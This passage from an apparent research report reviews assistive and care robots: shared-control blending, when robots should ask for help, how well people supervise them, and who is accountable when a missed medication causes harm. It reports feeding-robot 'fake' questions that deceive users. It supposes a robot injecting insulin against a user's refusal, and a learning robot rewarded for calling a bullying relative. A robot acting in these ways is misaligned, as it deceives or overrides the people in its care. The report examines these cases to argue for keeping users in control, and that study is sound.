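The number *a* runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the user has direct control, and at 1 the robot ignores her commands. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that *a* should depend on the robot's confidence in its inference. One of their measures of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the inferred goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres from the goal and 0.75 at 10 centimetres.

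Suppose the user wants a cup of water straight ahead, and there is a mug of hot tea to the right. Each command gives two speeds in centimetres per second, rightward and forward, in that order. Her hand pulls to the right, so she commands (4, 8), which points 27 degrees to the right of the cup. The table shows what the arm does.

| Inferred goal | Robot's command | *a* | Final command | Angle from the cup |
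|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water (right) | (0, 10) | 0.5 | (2, 9) | 13° |
| Water (right) | (0, 10) | 0.8 | (0.8, 9.6) | 5° |
| Tea (wrong) | (10, 0) | 0.2 | (5.2, 6.4) | 39° |
| Tea (wrong) | (10, 0) | 0.8 | (8.8, 1.6) | 80° |

A high *a* almost removes her error when the robot is right, but sends the arm nearly straight at the hot tea when the robot is wrong.

She will probably try to stop it. If she pushes left as hard as she can, at (−10, 0), the final sideways speed is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6 centimetres per second, so the arm keeps moving right. She can reverse it only if *a* falls below 0.5. Letting go of the joystick would stop the arm under direct control, but here it only sets her command to zero, and the arm continues towards the tea at 8 centimetres per second.

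Dragan and Srinivasa expect the problem to correct itself, because pushing against the robot lowers its confidence and returns control to the user. This depends on how the robot measures confidence. With a joystick, the robot infers where the user wants the arm to be next by starting from the arm's current position. If confidence rises as the intended position gets closer to the inferred goal, the robot can become more confident by moving toward the wrong goal. The researchers also prove that, except in contrived cases, the user can always get the arm out of a standstill. This guarantee is useful, but it does not cover whether the arm goes where she wants.

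Shared control can also miss a refusal, because the robot chooses among things the user might be reaching for, and the options don't usually include "nothing". If a user pulls the arm back because she has had enough, the robot may treat the movement as a clumsy reach for something else. A stop command should therefore bypass the formula, since a refusal given only 20 per cent weight is useless. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot has a separate emergency button within the user's reach, as well as a pause control in its app.

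Blending can go wrong even if both commands are sensible. Suppose the user commands (−6, 8) to pass a glass on the left, while the robot commands (6, 8) to pass it on the right. With *a* at 0.5, the blended command is (0, 8), which moves the arm into the glass. For such cases, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, train a robot to give the person more control at decision points, where there are two ways around an obstacle or two possible goals. The robot detects these points by representing each option as a spread of directions and checking whether the spreads form separate peaks.

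### What a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa also measured how much help people wanted. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies, and each tried a timid and an aggressive version of the assistance. The timid version never took over completely, while the aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. They made some tasks hard by placing the object at the edge of the arm's reach, and made the robot infer the wrong object half the time.

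A wrong inference added 30 seconds to a task on average. The aggressive version was 19 seconds slower overall, mainly because the robot was wrong so often. The researchers estimated that this version would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

This figure only measures speed. A user might accept one wrong guess in six with grapes but none with hot tea. Some students disliked the robot's mistakes much more than the lost time would explain. On easy tasks where the robot guessed right, some preferred the timid version, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

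Others didn't realise that they were no longer in control as they followed the aggressive robot's movements, because the robot was doing what they intended. A person's sense of agency can therefore be high even when she controls very little, and a high score for it doesn't prove that she could have made the arm do anything else.

Whoever sets *a* decides how much the user's command counts, and there is a good case for letting the user set it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the right amount of help depends partly on the particular user. In a project described on Northwestern University's *Shared Control* page, people with and without spinal cord injuries explained aloud how they wanted to divide control, and the researchers adjusted the blending to match. A developer would still need to set limits, such as how fast the arm can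 approach a face.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In many shared-control methods, the robot waits until one goal is probable enough and then helps the user reach it. If several objects are close together, the user may be most of the way to the one she wants before she gets any help. If the robot commits sooner, it may choose the wrong object.

The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani and colleagues, 2015) can help before it knows the user's goal. It keeps a probability for every possible goal and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them. The paper treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when an important fact is hidden, in this case the user's goal. An exact solution would take too much computing, so the robot approximates one. It calculates the cost of each movement under each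 goal, assuming it will learn the true goal immediately afterwards, and averages these costs using the current probabilities.

Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The arm can move 10 centimetres straight forward or 10 centimetres towards the left cup. The table shows the distance that would remain after each move.

| Movement | To the left cup | To the right cup | Average at 50:50 | Average if left is 90% likely |
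|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight forward | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Towards the left cup | 31.2 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

When the user is equally likely to want either cup, moving forward is better. It saves her almost 10 centimetres of steering whichever cup she wants, and she can still choose either. When she is 90 per cent likely to want the left cup, heading for it is better. Heading for the left cup becomes better than moving forward at about 74 per cent. A robot that waited until it was 90 per cent sure would give no help before then.

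A drawback of this approximation is that the robot never chooses a movement to help it find out the goal, because it plans as though it will know the goal after one step. For example, it won't pause between the cups to see which way the user steers. It also still needs a list of goals and a good estimate of their probabilities. If the user wants the napkin and nobody has listed it, the robot will help her towards the cups.

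Planning over several goals suits cases where the options are close together and equally harmless. It is less suitable if the user's insulin pen is next to her reading glasses and she hasn't decided whether to take a dose. Moving towards both would save her some steering but would also bring her closer to an injection she may not want, so the robot should wait for her to choose.

### Do users want the robot to do more?

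Early studies seemed to disagree. In 2011, You and Hauser found that people using a simulated arm in a complicated space preferred to click on the goal and let the robot do everything else. Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) tested an assistive arm with people who had spinal cord injuries. Dragan and Srinivasa report that these users preferred manual control to the autonomous mode for tasks such as grasping objects.

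Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Autonomy saved a lot of time in You and Hauser's study, while in Kim's the two modes took about equally long. Their own results fit this explanation, since the students preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and were split on easy ones. Robots and controls have changed since these studies, and eight students can't represent people who will depend on a robotic arm at every meal.

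Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) worked with people closer to the intended users. In the laboratory, a robot fed pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the low-autonomy version, they chose the fruit, how the fork should pick it up, when it should approach and at what angle it should reach the mouth. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of the last three decisions. Each of these three versions also had a trial with a deliberate mistake, which the robot corrected after one try. Eight more people with mobility impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot.

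The ratings did not differ statistically significantly between the levels of autonomy. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous robot they had tried earlier, but they were still willing to use it. The groups were too small to show that people have no preference, but the result gives reason to doubt that every increase in automation will please them, particularly since automating one step out of several did not noticeably reduce the effort.

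Even in the low-autonomy version, the robot planned and carried out every arm movement. The study therefore compared forms of what this report calls supervised autonomy, which differed in how many questions the robot asked. It can't show whether people would prefer direct or shared control.

The participants' comments varied more than the averages indicate. One man with almost no movement below the neck wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed, a preference that a robot can learn from its user. Another wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask him how to proceed. On average, participants would tolerate failure rates of about 30 per cent in picking up food and about 25 per cent in bringing it to the mouth.

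The six people with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the questions about autonomy. They also found the robot more useful in general. They may have had fewer other ways to eat by themselves, so their ratings don't necessarily show that more severely disabled people want more autonomy.

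### The risk of the task

Yang and colleagues (2025) had 21 participants rate their sense of agency with four household robots and asked which robot they would choose for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching mail, participants most often chose the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For playing a board game with their mother or feeding the dog, most wanted to drive the robot themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, many again ranked driving first, and they ranked the fully autonomous robot last. Participants also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

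When a professional operator drives the robot, the user's predicted sense of agency rises from 1.4 to 2.6 if they trust the operator, about the same as with a robot the user has taught. More than a third of participants raised privacy or trust concerns about the low-risk tasks, such as a stranger seeing their address on a parcel. Users may therefore find an operator they have met and chosen much more acceptable than whoever the company has on shift.

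This small, young sample is a poor guide to what disabled users want. Yang and colleagues recruited mostly women through an American university, and the participants generally had little experience with robots. The researchers recommend working with physically disabled people next. The survey also left out shared control, so it can't show how much agency people feel when they and the robot steer together. A 2025 study by Collier, Narayan and Admoni, which Yang and colleagues cite, tested shared control and found that more robot autonomy improved performance in a grasping task but reduced the sense of agency.

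### Ten meals at home

Unlike the earlier feeding studies, Nanavati and colleagues (2025) let people eat whole meals outside the laboratory. Six people who need help with eating used the robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Once the user tapped on a bite, the robot picked up the food and delivered it by itself, normally waiting for permission between stages.

A typical bite with the robot took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers had to step in at least once during every meal. Even so, users rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Their ratings for ease of use ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who can sometimes feed himself with his own technique, so he had less to gain from the robot.

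One of the six, a man of 43 who controls devices with his mouth, then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He could let it work by itself, pause it or steer it directly. In six meals, the robot by itself brought at least 80 per cent of bites to his mouth, and in five it by itself picked up at least 80 per cent. For the rest, he mixed the modes.

When the lighting made face detection unreliable, he steered the fork himself because he didn't want the robot approaching his eyes. This took many separate movements, so he changed the arm's waiting position. He could then press one button to turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth. At other times, he let the robot move above the food, then paused it and finished the pick-up himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept failing and he could do nothing about it.

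He didn't want to control everything, though. When the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's map of obstacles, he told them to automate it completely. He also found that he couldn't eat and work at the same time, because the robot needed too much of his attention. This bothered him much less when he ate dinner in front of the television.

This study is the most realistic of those discussed here, but its evidence comes from one man over five days, with researchers in the house. He had helped to develop the robot and is a co-author of the paper, so he may have been unusually patient with it and unusually skilled at working around its faults.

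### Three explanations

People might want control for its own sake, because steering the fork is part of feeding oneself. The students who chose slower help to feel in charge are evidence for this, as is the man who looked forward to "me feeding me". The users with spinal cord injuries in Kim's study provide some evidence too. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that study compared the modes without any robot errors, so the users weren't choosing manual control to escape mistakes they had seen, though they may still have expected some.

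Alternatively, people might want control because robots fail. Most of what happened during the ten meals at home fits this explanation. The man took over when the robot couldn't find his face or pick up his food, and otherwise largely let it work. If this were the only reason, better robots would gradually remove the need for shared control, and an emergency button would be enough.

People may also want different amounts of control at different times. Yang and colleagues' participants would let a robot water the plants but not prepare food for a child with allergies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the way people wanted to give commands also depended on the occasion: they liked voice control when eating alone but preferred a screen in company. Tiredness may matter as well, since steering that is satisfying at breakfast could be exhausting by evening, but none of the recent studies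 tested this.

The third explanation describes the evidence best, but it partly depends on the second. The expected harm from a mistake is its probability multiplied by its severity, so a failure rate of one in a hundred matters far more for tasks involving allergies than for watering plants. People could therefore want more control over risky tasks purely because robots fail, in which case the variation in their preferences wouldn't show that they value control more when the stakes are high.

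To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how much extra time people will accept in exchange for control. Suppose a user can have each bite in one minute if the robot steers, or in a minute and forty seconds if she shares the steering, and both methods otherwise work equally well. Researchers could vary the delay to find how long it must be before she lets the robot steer. They would need to repeat this over several months, with safe and risky foods, when she is rested and when she is tired, and before and after the robot makes a mistake.

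If a user wants control for its own sake, she should keep giving up time for it even after months without a failure. If she wants it because robots fail, she should give up less time as the robot's record improves, and much more after a mistake. The difference between the time she gives up for risky foods and for safe ones should also shrink as the record improves. If tiredness has a separate effect, she should hand over more control in the evening whatever the robot's record.

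Such a study would need more than one disabled user who eats with the robot regularly. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues recruited 24 people with limited use of their arms for a shared-control study in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, so a reasonable sample is possible, though keeping that many robots working in people's homes for months would be much harder. Until someone runs such a study, developers can't assume that users will stop wanting to steer once the robot is reliable. The safer design lets the user choose between direct and shared control at each stage of the meal.

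## When the robot should ask for help, and how well people supervise it

One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' feeding study wanted the robot to act on its own until something went wrong, and then ask him what to do. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. It would spare him most of the steering, but it works only if the robot recognises when to ask and he gives a good answer.

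### Three reasons to ask

A robot may ask a person for help because it is uncertain about a fact, because it isn't allowed to make the decision, or because it has failed. The person needs to respond differently in each case.

| Reason | Example | What the robot needs | Would a more capable robot still ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | It cannot tell whether the user swallowed her tablet | A fact | Less often |
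| No permission | The user has refused her insulin | A decision from someone entitled to make it | Yes |
| Failure | It has dropped the same piece of chicken three times | Practical help or another method | Less often |

Suppose the robot heard the refusal clearly, knows that the insulin is critical and has checked that nobody has already given it. It may be 99.9 per cent sure of all this, but it still has no permission to inject her. (Who, if anyone, could overrule her is the dispute between stakeholders described earlier.)

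Permission to give an injection has to be a separate check, such as a SLEEC rule, that the robot applies before it weighs anything else. Injecting someone who has refused is wrong even if the robot has every fact right. If a designer instead treated an unauthorised injection as a mistake with a very large penalty, the expected penalty would fall as a mistake became less likely, and a robot that became sure enough of its facts would stop asking.

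The robot may also fail without noticing. If its software wrongly registers that a spoon is in the user's mouth, nothing prompts the robot to ask for help. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) finds that most methods for recovering from failures with human help rely on the robot to detect the failure and ask, and few let the person start the recovery. The user therefore needs a way to tell the robot that something is wrong without waiting to be asked.

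### Weighing a question against a mistake

When only a fact is in doubt, the basic test is to ask if

*p* × *C* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot will make a mistake if it acts alone, *C* is how bad the mistake would be, and *A* is the burden of asking, which includes the interruption, the delay and the effort of answering.

Suppose a question about how to pick up a bite of food bothers the user one-fifth as much as a dropped bite. The robot should then ask if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of dropping the bite. If the chance is 10 per cent, it should try without asking, because the risk of a drop is only half as bad for the user, on average, as the question.

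Suppose the user's heart tablet is gone from the dispenser, and the robot is 97 per cent sure that she swallowed it. If she didn't, she will miss a dose, which is as bad as 200 dropped bites. The expected loss is 0.03 × 200 = 6. Asking her counts as a loss of only 0.2, so the robot should ask. Calling a nurse counts as a loss of 10, which is more than 6, so the robot shouldn't do that yet. If the user can't remember and the chance of a missed dose rises to 30 per cent, the expected loss becomes 60 and the robot should call the nurse. The robot should ask about the tablet but not the bite, even though it is surer about the tablet, because a missed dose is so much worse than a dropped bite.

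This version of the test assumes that the answer will be correct. If the person asked has a probability *q* of being wrong, asking reduces the risk from *p* to *q*, and the test becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *A*

With the figures above, calling the nurse is worthwhile only if her chance of being wrong is below 25 per cent. A temporary nurse who has never met the user and has no record of the day's doses might be wrong more often than that.

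All these penalties are invented. A developer who sets them for a real robot is making value judgements, much like someone choosing how readily a feeding arm should stop. The penalties also change during use, since a tenth question at lunch is probably more annoying than the first.

### Conformal prediction

The test also needs a reliable value for *p*, which is hard to get from a language model because it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method turns a model's confidence scores into a shortlist that contains the right option at a chosen rate.

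In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores all five. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

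The developer sets the cut-off using past cases in which people have marked the right answer. Suppose there are 19 such cases, and the shortlist should contain the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time. The developer adds one to the number of cases and multiplies by the target, which gives 20 × 0.8 = 16. They then rank the model's scores for the 19 right answers from highest to lowest and use the sixteenth as the cut-off.

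Say this score is 0.30. A user asks for "my tablets", and the model gives 0.48 to the white ones, 0.35 to the blue ones and 0.12 to both. Two options reach the cut-off, so the robot asks, "White or blue?" With a 95 per cent target, the cut-off would be the lowest of the 19 scores. If that score were 0.10, all three options would reach it. A higher target therefore leads the robot to ask more questions or longer ones.

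Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases for each calibration. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to the partly hidden preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. With a target of 75 per cent, the robot completed 74 per cent of the trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92 per cent of trials, which would be tiring at every meal. A simpler method that used the same scores, adjusted to plan about as well, asked in every trial.

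In an office kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent, but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out. When Ren and colleagues tried a language model biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its planning target, but asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent. This is useful in a care robot because a worse model leads to more questions rather than more mistakes.

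The guarantee also holds only on average, across situations like the past cases. A 95 per cent target allows 50 failures in 1,000 decisions. If 50 of those decisions concern medicine and the rest concern food, the robot could get every medicine decision wrong and still meet its target. Developers would need to calibrate the robot separately for medicine decisions, with a stricter target.

Conformal prediction also can't establish that a robot has permission to act. It relies on past cases in which someone has marked the right answer. If developers mark "give the injection" as right whenever a user refuses insulin, only that option may reach the cut-off. The robot would then inject the user without asking, and this would count as a success under KnowNo.

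### Questions during a meal

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, tried to measure how much a robot's questions burden people. They ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants added numbers, transcribed a video or had no other task while a simulated robot asked them a question every minute or two. It might ask them to name a food, draw a box around a strawberry or explain why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of melon.

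Participants rated each question for demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. Workload, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.40 for the people with mobility limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The researchers used the ratings to build a model that predicts a user's workload from the questions she has recently answered.

One feeding robot can pick up food in six ways, or ask the user which to use. It compares a cautious estimate of its best method with a hopeful estimate of the runner-up. Suppose it expects a vertical fork to work 70 per cent of the time and a tilted one 60 per cent, and either figure could be off by 20 points. The vertical fork might then work only 50 per cent of the time and the tilted one 80 per cent, a gap of 30 points, or 0.3. The robot asks the user for help if this gap is larger than the user's predicted workload multiplied by a weight.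 With a weight of 0.5 and a predicted workload of 0.4, the product is 0.2, so the robot asks. If several questions raise the predicted workload to 0.7, the product becomes 0.35 and the robot acts without asking.

The researchers tested the rule with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. With the rule, the robot's success was 26 per cent higher than when it never asked for help, and its questions added 47 per cent less workload than when it always asked. In most trials it asked about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork, and picked up the carrot and melon without asking. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every version, perhaps because this person often asks for help in daily life.

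In a simulation in the same paper, the robot asked for help with 87 per cent of foods when it used a workload model that excluded the people with mobility limitations and the therapists. When it used a model based only on those two groups, it asked for help with 33 per cent. Its average success fell from 0.67 to 0.34, barely better than the 0.29 it achieved without asking. On the paper's combined measure of success and workload, always asking did about as well for this group as using their model. The simulation covered only three runs per setting, but it shows how assuming that disabled people find questions tiring could leave them with a robot that drops more food. Users should be able to set how much weight the robot gives to workload.

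*A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) also covers how a robot should choose what to ask about. Its robot has separate programs for identifying a food, finding it on the plate, choosing how to pick it up and placing the fork. If the robot has mistaken a tomato for a strawberry, asking where to put the fork won't correct the error. The robot therefore chooses its question based on how likely each program is to be wrong and how much effort the person would need to answer a question about it.

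In a laboratory study, ten people wearing resistance bands to restrict their movement were more satisfied with this robot than with versions that always or never asked. In another ten-person study, with a faulty food detector, the robot did better than a version that asked about its least confident program. Two people who need help with eating then tried it at home and also preferred it. One of them regularly used a tablet computer and said that answering a few extra questions on it was little trouble, though voice control would have been easier. The other was frustrated by how long the robot took, especially when it kept failing, so a robot that never asked would have been more work for this user.

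The number of questions a robot asks is a poor measure of how much they burden people. In *Assist-As-Needed*, healthy participants looked for medicines with a robot that either only spoke or also pointed and led the way. Participants had more exchanges with the version that pointed and led (5.5 rounds compared with 3), but their workload score was slightly lower and they found the medicine in about a third of the time. Workload was low with both versions, so the difference in scores may mean little.

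Some users may also want the robot to ask. In *Beyond Failure Recovery* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people used a slider to set how involved they wanted to be while a robot picked up food. The robot asked extra questions when it predicted that their involvement would fall below this level. Nine of the ten participants preferred this robot to one using Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 rule, though none had a mobility limitation. One participant said that more control was better "before it gets tiring".

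However, about 52 per cent of the questions were what the researchers call "fake" queries, in which the robot asked what shape a piece of food was but the answer had no effect on what it did next. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be deceptive. It is also unnecessary, because the robot could keep the user involved by giving her real decisions to make, such as which piece she wants next or whether she would like a pause.

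### Whom to ask

At lunch the robot usually asks the user, but it may need to ask someone else about other decisions. The table compares four people a home robot might contact.

| Person | What they know | What they may decide | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What she wants and how she feels | Her own care, while she has capacity | Present, but perhaps asleep or confused | No one else learns anything |
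| Family member | Her habits and what happened earlier | What she has asked them to decide | Varies | May learn things she would rather keep from them |
| Nurse | The effects of a missed dose | Clinical matters, with her consent | Often busy, especially at night | Bound by confidentiality |
| Remote operator | How the robot works and what its cameras show | How to move the robot, once she has let them in | During a shift or booked session | A stranger sees into her home |

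Whom the robot should ask depends partly on why it needs help. If its arm has jammed, an operator may be the best person to free it. If it doesn't know whether the user has had her insulin, her daughter may be able to tell it at once, while an operator could only guess. If the user has refused the dose, neither of them can give the robot permission to inject her.

The robot should normally ask the user first, since she is present and most of the decisions are hers. But if she doesn't respond after a fall, it should call someone else instead of repeating the question. The first person it calls may be unable to answer, such as a daughter who is on a plane, so someone has to decide at set-up the order of calls and how long the robot waits before trying the next person.

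Finding someone available to help a robot is a particular problem in care homes. The senior living facility where Stegner and colleagues worked had 60 assisted-living apartments and was often understaffed or relied on temporary workers. If each apartment had a robot that called staff twice a day, which would seem reasonable to someone designing a single robot, staff would receive an average of five calls an hour, day and night.

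Companies that sell home robots partly solve the problem of finding an available helper by employing the helpers themselves. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it told buyers they could schedule one of its experts to guide the robot through a chore it had not learned. A scheduled session works for folding laundry, but it is little use when the robot gets stuck halfway through lifting someone's leg into their trousers.

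Some participants in Yang and colleagues' survey ranked operator-driven robots lower for minor chores because they didn't want to waste the operator's time. A user who feels this way may put up with a bad result instead of asking for help. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people preferred operators to see filtered video, which protects the user's privacy. But a filter that blurs the user's face could keep the operator from seeing that she is choking.

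Operators would also need clear limits on what they may do. If the robot may not give insulin to someone who has refused it, an operator should not be able to give it through the robot. Otherwise, the company's employee would be making a medical decision about a stranger through a camera.

### Whether the person asked will judge well

KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person picking the right option, and Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 rule assumes the user knows the best way to pick up each food. In simulations in their 2026 paper, the robot's results got worse as the helper became less reliable.

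In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption for a robot that explores tunnels. They point out that human help can be late, inconsistent or wrong, and that too many alerts make people stop paying attention. Their robot learned from 134 recorded runs, which showed how much ground it had covered alone and how much after someone stepped in. It asks for help when it is unlikely to get far by itself and help is likely to make a difference. In simulations and tests with real users, it explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novices benefited, and experts did no worse.

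This approach would need care in a home, because it depends on what counts as progress. Jiang and colleagues penalise the robot for an alert if the person's help doesn't lead to new exploration. Suppose a medicine robot learned the same way, with progress measured in doses taken. It would learn to call a relative who bullied the user into taking her tablet rather than a nurse who listened to her and accepted her refusal, because the nurse's response would count as unhelpful.

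Even a competent person may judge badly after the robot has worked well for a long time. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments using the four-stage model described earlier. More automation improved performance while everything worked, and tended to reduce people's workload. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

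The finding matters for the medicine case, although the experiments didn't involve care robots. If the robot only reports that the user has missed a dose, her daughter has to think about what to do and learns what normally happens. If the robot has chosen the response for months and calls her only when something is wrong, she has to judge an unusual case without that background. The call should therefore give her the facts, such as which dose is due, what her mother said, what the robot couldn't check and how long the decision can wait.

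People can also go along with a robot they have reason to doubt. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had a home companion robot make unusual requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant pot. Participants who had already seen the robot behave faultily rated it as less reliable and trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. They were more influenced by whether the effects of a request could be undone. People might therefore be more careful about an injection, which can't be undone, but guests in an experiment may also comply out of politeness.

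Health workers often make the opposite mistake when warnings are frequent, and dismiss them too readily. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computer systems that warn doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings. Many of the overrides were probably justified, because these systems also warn about minor risks, but a doctor who dismisses warnings all day can easily dismiss one that matters. If a robot reports every time a patient refuses a vitamin, a nurse could likewise miss an important report.

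It is also hard to tell whether a supervisor is paying attention. Suppose a daughter supervises her mother's robot, which asks for approval 1,000 times and proposes the wrong action in 10 cases. If she approves everything, she will be right 99 per cent of the time but catch none of the mistakes, and she may be partly liable for them. An employer could test a professional supervisor with false alarms, but inventing an emergency about someone's mother would be cruel. Simulated cases during training would be kinder, though people may be more alert when they know they are being tested.

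The feeding studies don't settle how well people supervise care robots. Most participants answered questions in a single session about food they could see in front of them, whereas a nurse might be taking her fortieth call of the night about a resident she can't see.

### Teaching the robot by correcting it

A robot can ask fewer questions if it learns from the answers. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested such a method in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy from In Situ Human Guidance*. The robot proposes an action, and a supervisor can cancel it, let it go ahead or choose a different one. The robot learns from each response, so the supervisor should have less to correct over time.

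Senft and colleagues intended their method for therapy as well as education, but they tested it on a robot that tutored children. A person guided the robot while the children played an educational game, and it learned to act appropriately by itself from a limited number of demonstrations. In rehabilitation, a robot might propose ending an exercise because the patient has stopped moving. A therapist who sees that the patient is only catching his breath would cancel the proposal, and the robot could learn to wait longer.

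The method uses the therapist's expertise without requiring her to write rules. It also lets her intervene before a mistake affects the patient. But if the robot acts unless she stops it, it may act while she is busy with another patient, so actions that could hurt someone should require her explicit agreement.

When the therapist makes fewer corrections, the robot may have improved, or the therapist may have stopped watching closely. A colleague could check by independently reviewing a sample of sessions. Suppose the therapist's corrections fall from 20 per 100 proposals to 2. The robot has probably learned if the colleague would also have corrected about 2, but if the colleague would have corrected 15, the therapist has stopped noticing the robot's mistakes.

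*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift outside care, for robots that handle objects at four workstations. Software is first trained to recover from failures in a simulated copy of the workstation. It then supervises the real robots, asks people for help when necessary and uses the results for further training. Over successive rounds, people intervened less and the robots succeeded more often. If success had not risen, the fall in intervention could have meant that people had stopped helping.

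Learning of this kind suits questions about facts and failures. After enough corrections, a feeding robot may no longer need to ask how to pick up a banana. But when a robot needs the user's permission, it should keep asking until she tells it to stop asking. If she has agreed 50 times to let it call her daughter, she may have done so because she could say no each time.

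## Who is accountable for a divided decision

Suppose a user with heart failure needs a water tablet every morning to stop fluid building up in her lungs. Her daughter set up the robot and entered the tablet as non-critical, so when the user refuses it, the robot leaves her alone and adds one to its count of refusals. She refuses it on the first three days. On the fourth, she hides the tablet in her napkin, but the robot's camera software records it as swallowed, so the count goes back to zero. She refuses the tablet every day after that. On day 15 the robot calls the support team, but the nurse on duty misses the alert, and on day 17 an ambulance takes the user to hospital.

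This robot follows Townsend and colleagues' rule that a robot should call for support after the user refuses a non-critical medicine ten times, but it restarts the count whenever the user takes a dose. It also has the error in their code that delays the call until the eleventh refusal.

### Five contributions to one harm

The table shows what would have happened if only one thing had been different.

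| Contribution | Who made it | If only this had been different |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of ten refusals | Stakeholders, at design time | With a limit of three, the alert comes on day 8 |
| Code that calls one refusal late | The developer's engineers | The alert comes on day 14 |
| The tablet entered as non-critical | The daughter, at set-up | The alert comes on day 1 |
| A hidden tablet recorded as swallowed | The maker of the camera software | The alert comes on day 11 |
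| A missed alert | The nurse on duty | The alert still comes on day 15, but someone reads it |

How much each mistake affected the timing is a poor guide to blame. The daughter's mistake had the largest effect, but she may have faced a screen with two options and a tablet that nobody had explained to her. The engineers' slip had the smallest effect, one day, but it is in every robot the company has sold.

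The faults also interact. Lowering the limit to three brings the alert forward by seven days, and correcting the code brings it forward by one. Doing both brings it forward by twelve, to day 3, because the robot then calls before the user has hidden any tablets. Adding up the separate effects therefore doesn't give each party's share of the delay.

The user also contributed by refusing the tablet. If she had capacity and understood the risk, she was entitled to refuse, and nobody wronged her by leaving the tablet in the dispenser. But she may have thought the tablet didn't matter because the robot accepted her refusal so easily. In that case, she could complain that nobody told her otherwise for more than two weeks.

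"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. A person *causes* the harm if it would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without their actions. The camera software's maker may have caused the harm without doing anything wrong, if it told the developer how often the software makes mistakes. A person is *answerable* for the harm if others can fairly ask them to explain and justify their part in it. The care provider is answerable for how many alerts it expects one nurse to handle, even though it never touched the robot's settings. A person is legally *liable* if the law makes them pay compensation or imposes a penalty. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable care to avoid it.

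### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. The makers of a machine that learns may be unable to do this. If its operators can't either, the machine can cause harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

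The camera software is the likeliest place for such a gap, since no engineer told it to treat a napkin as a mouth. But its maker could have measured how often it goes wrong. Suppose it records one missed dose in 50 as taken, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false reset during ten missed doses is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

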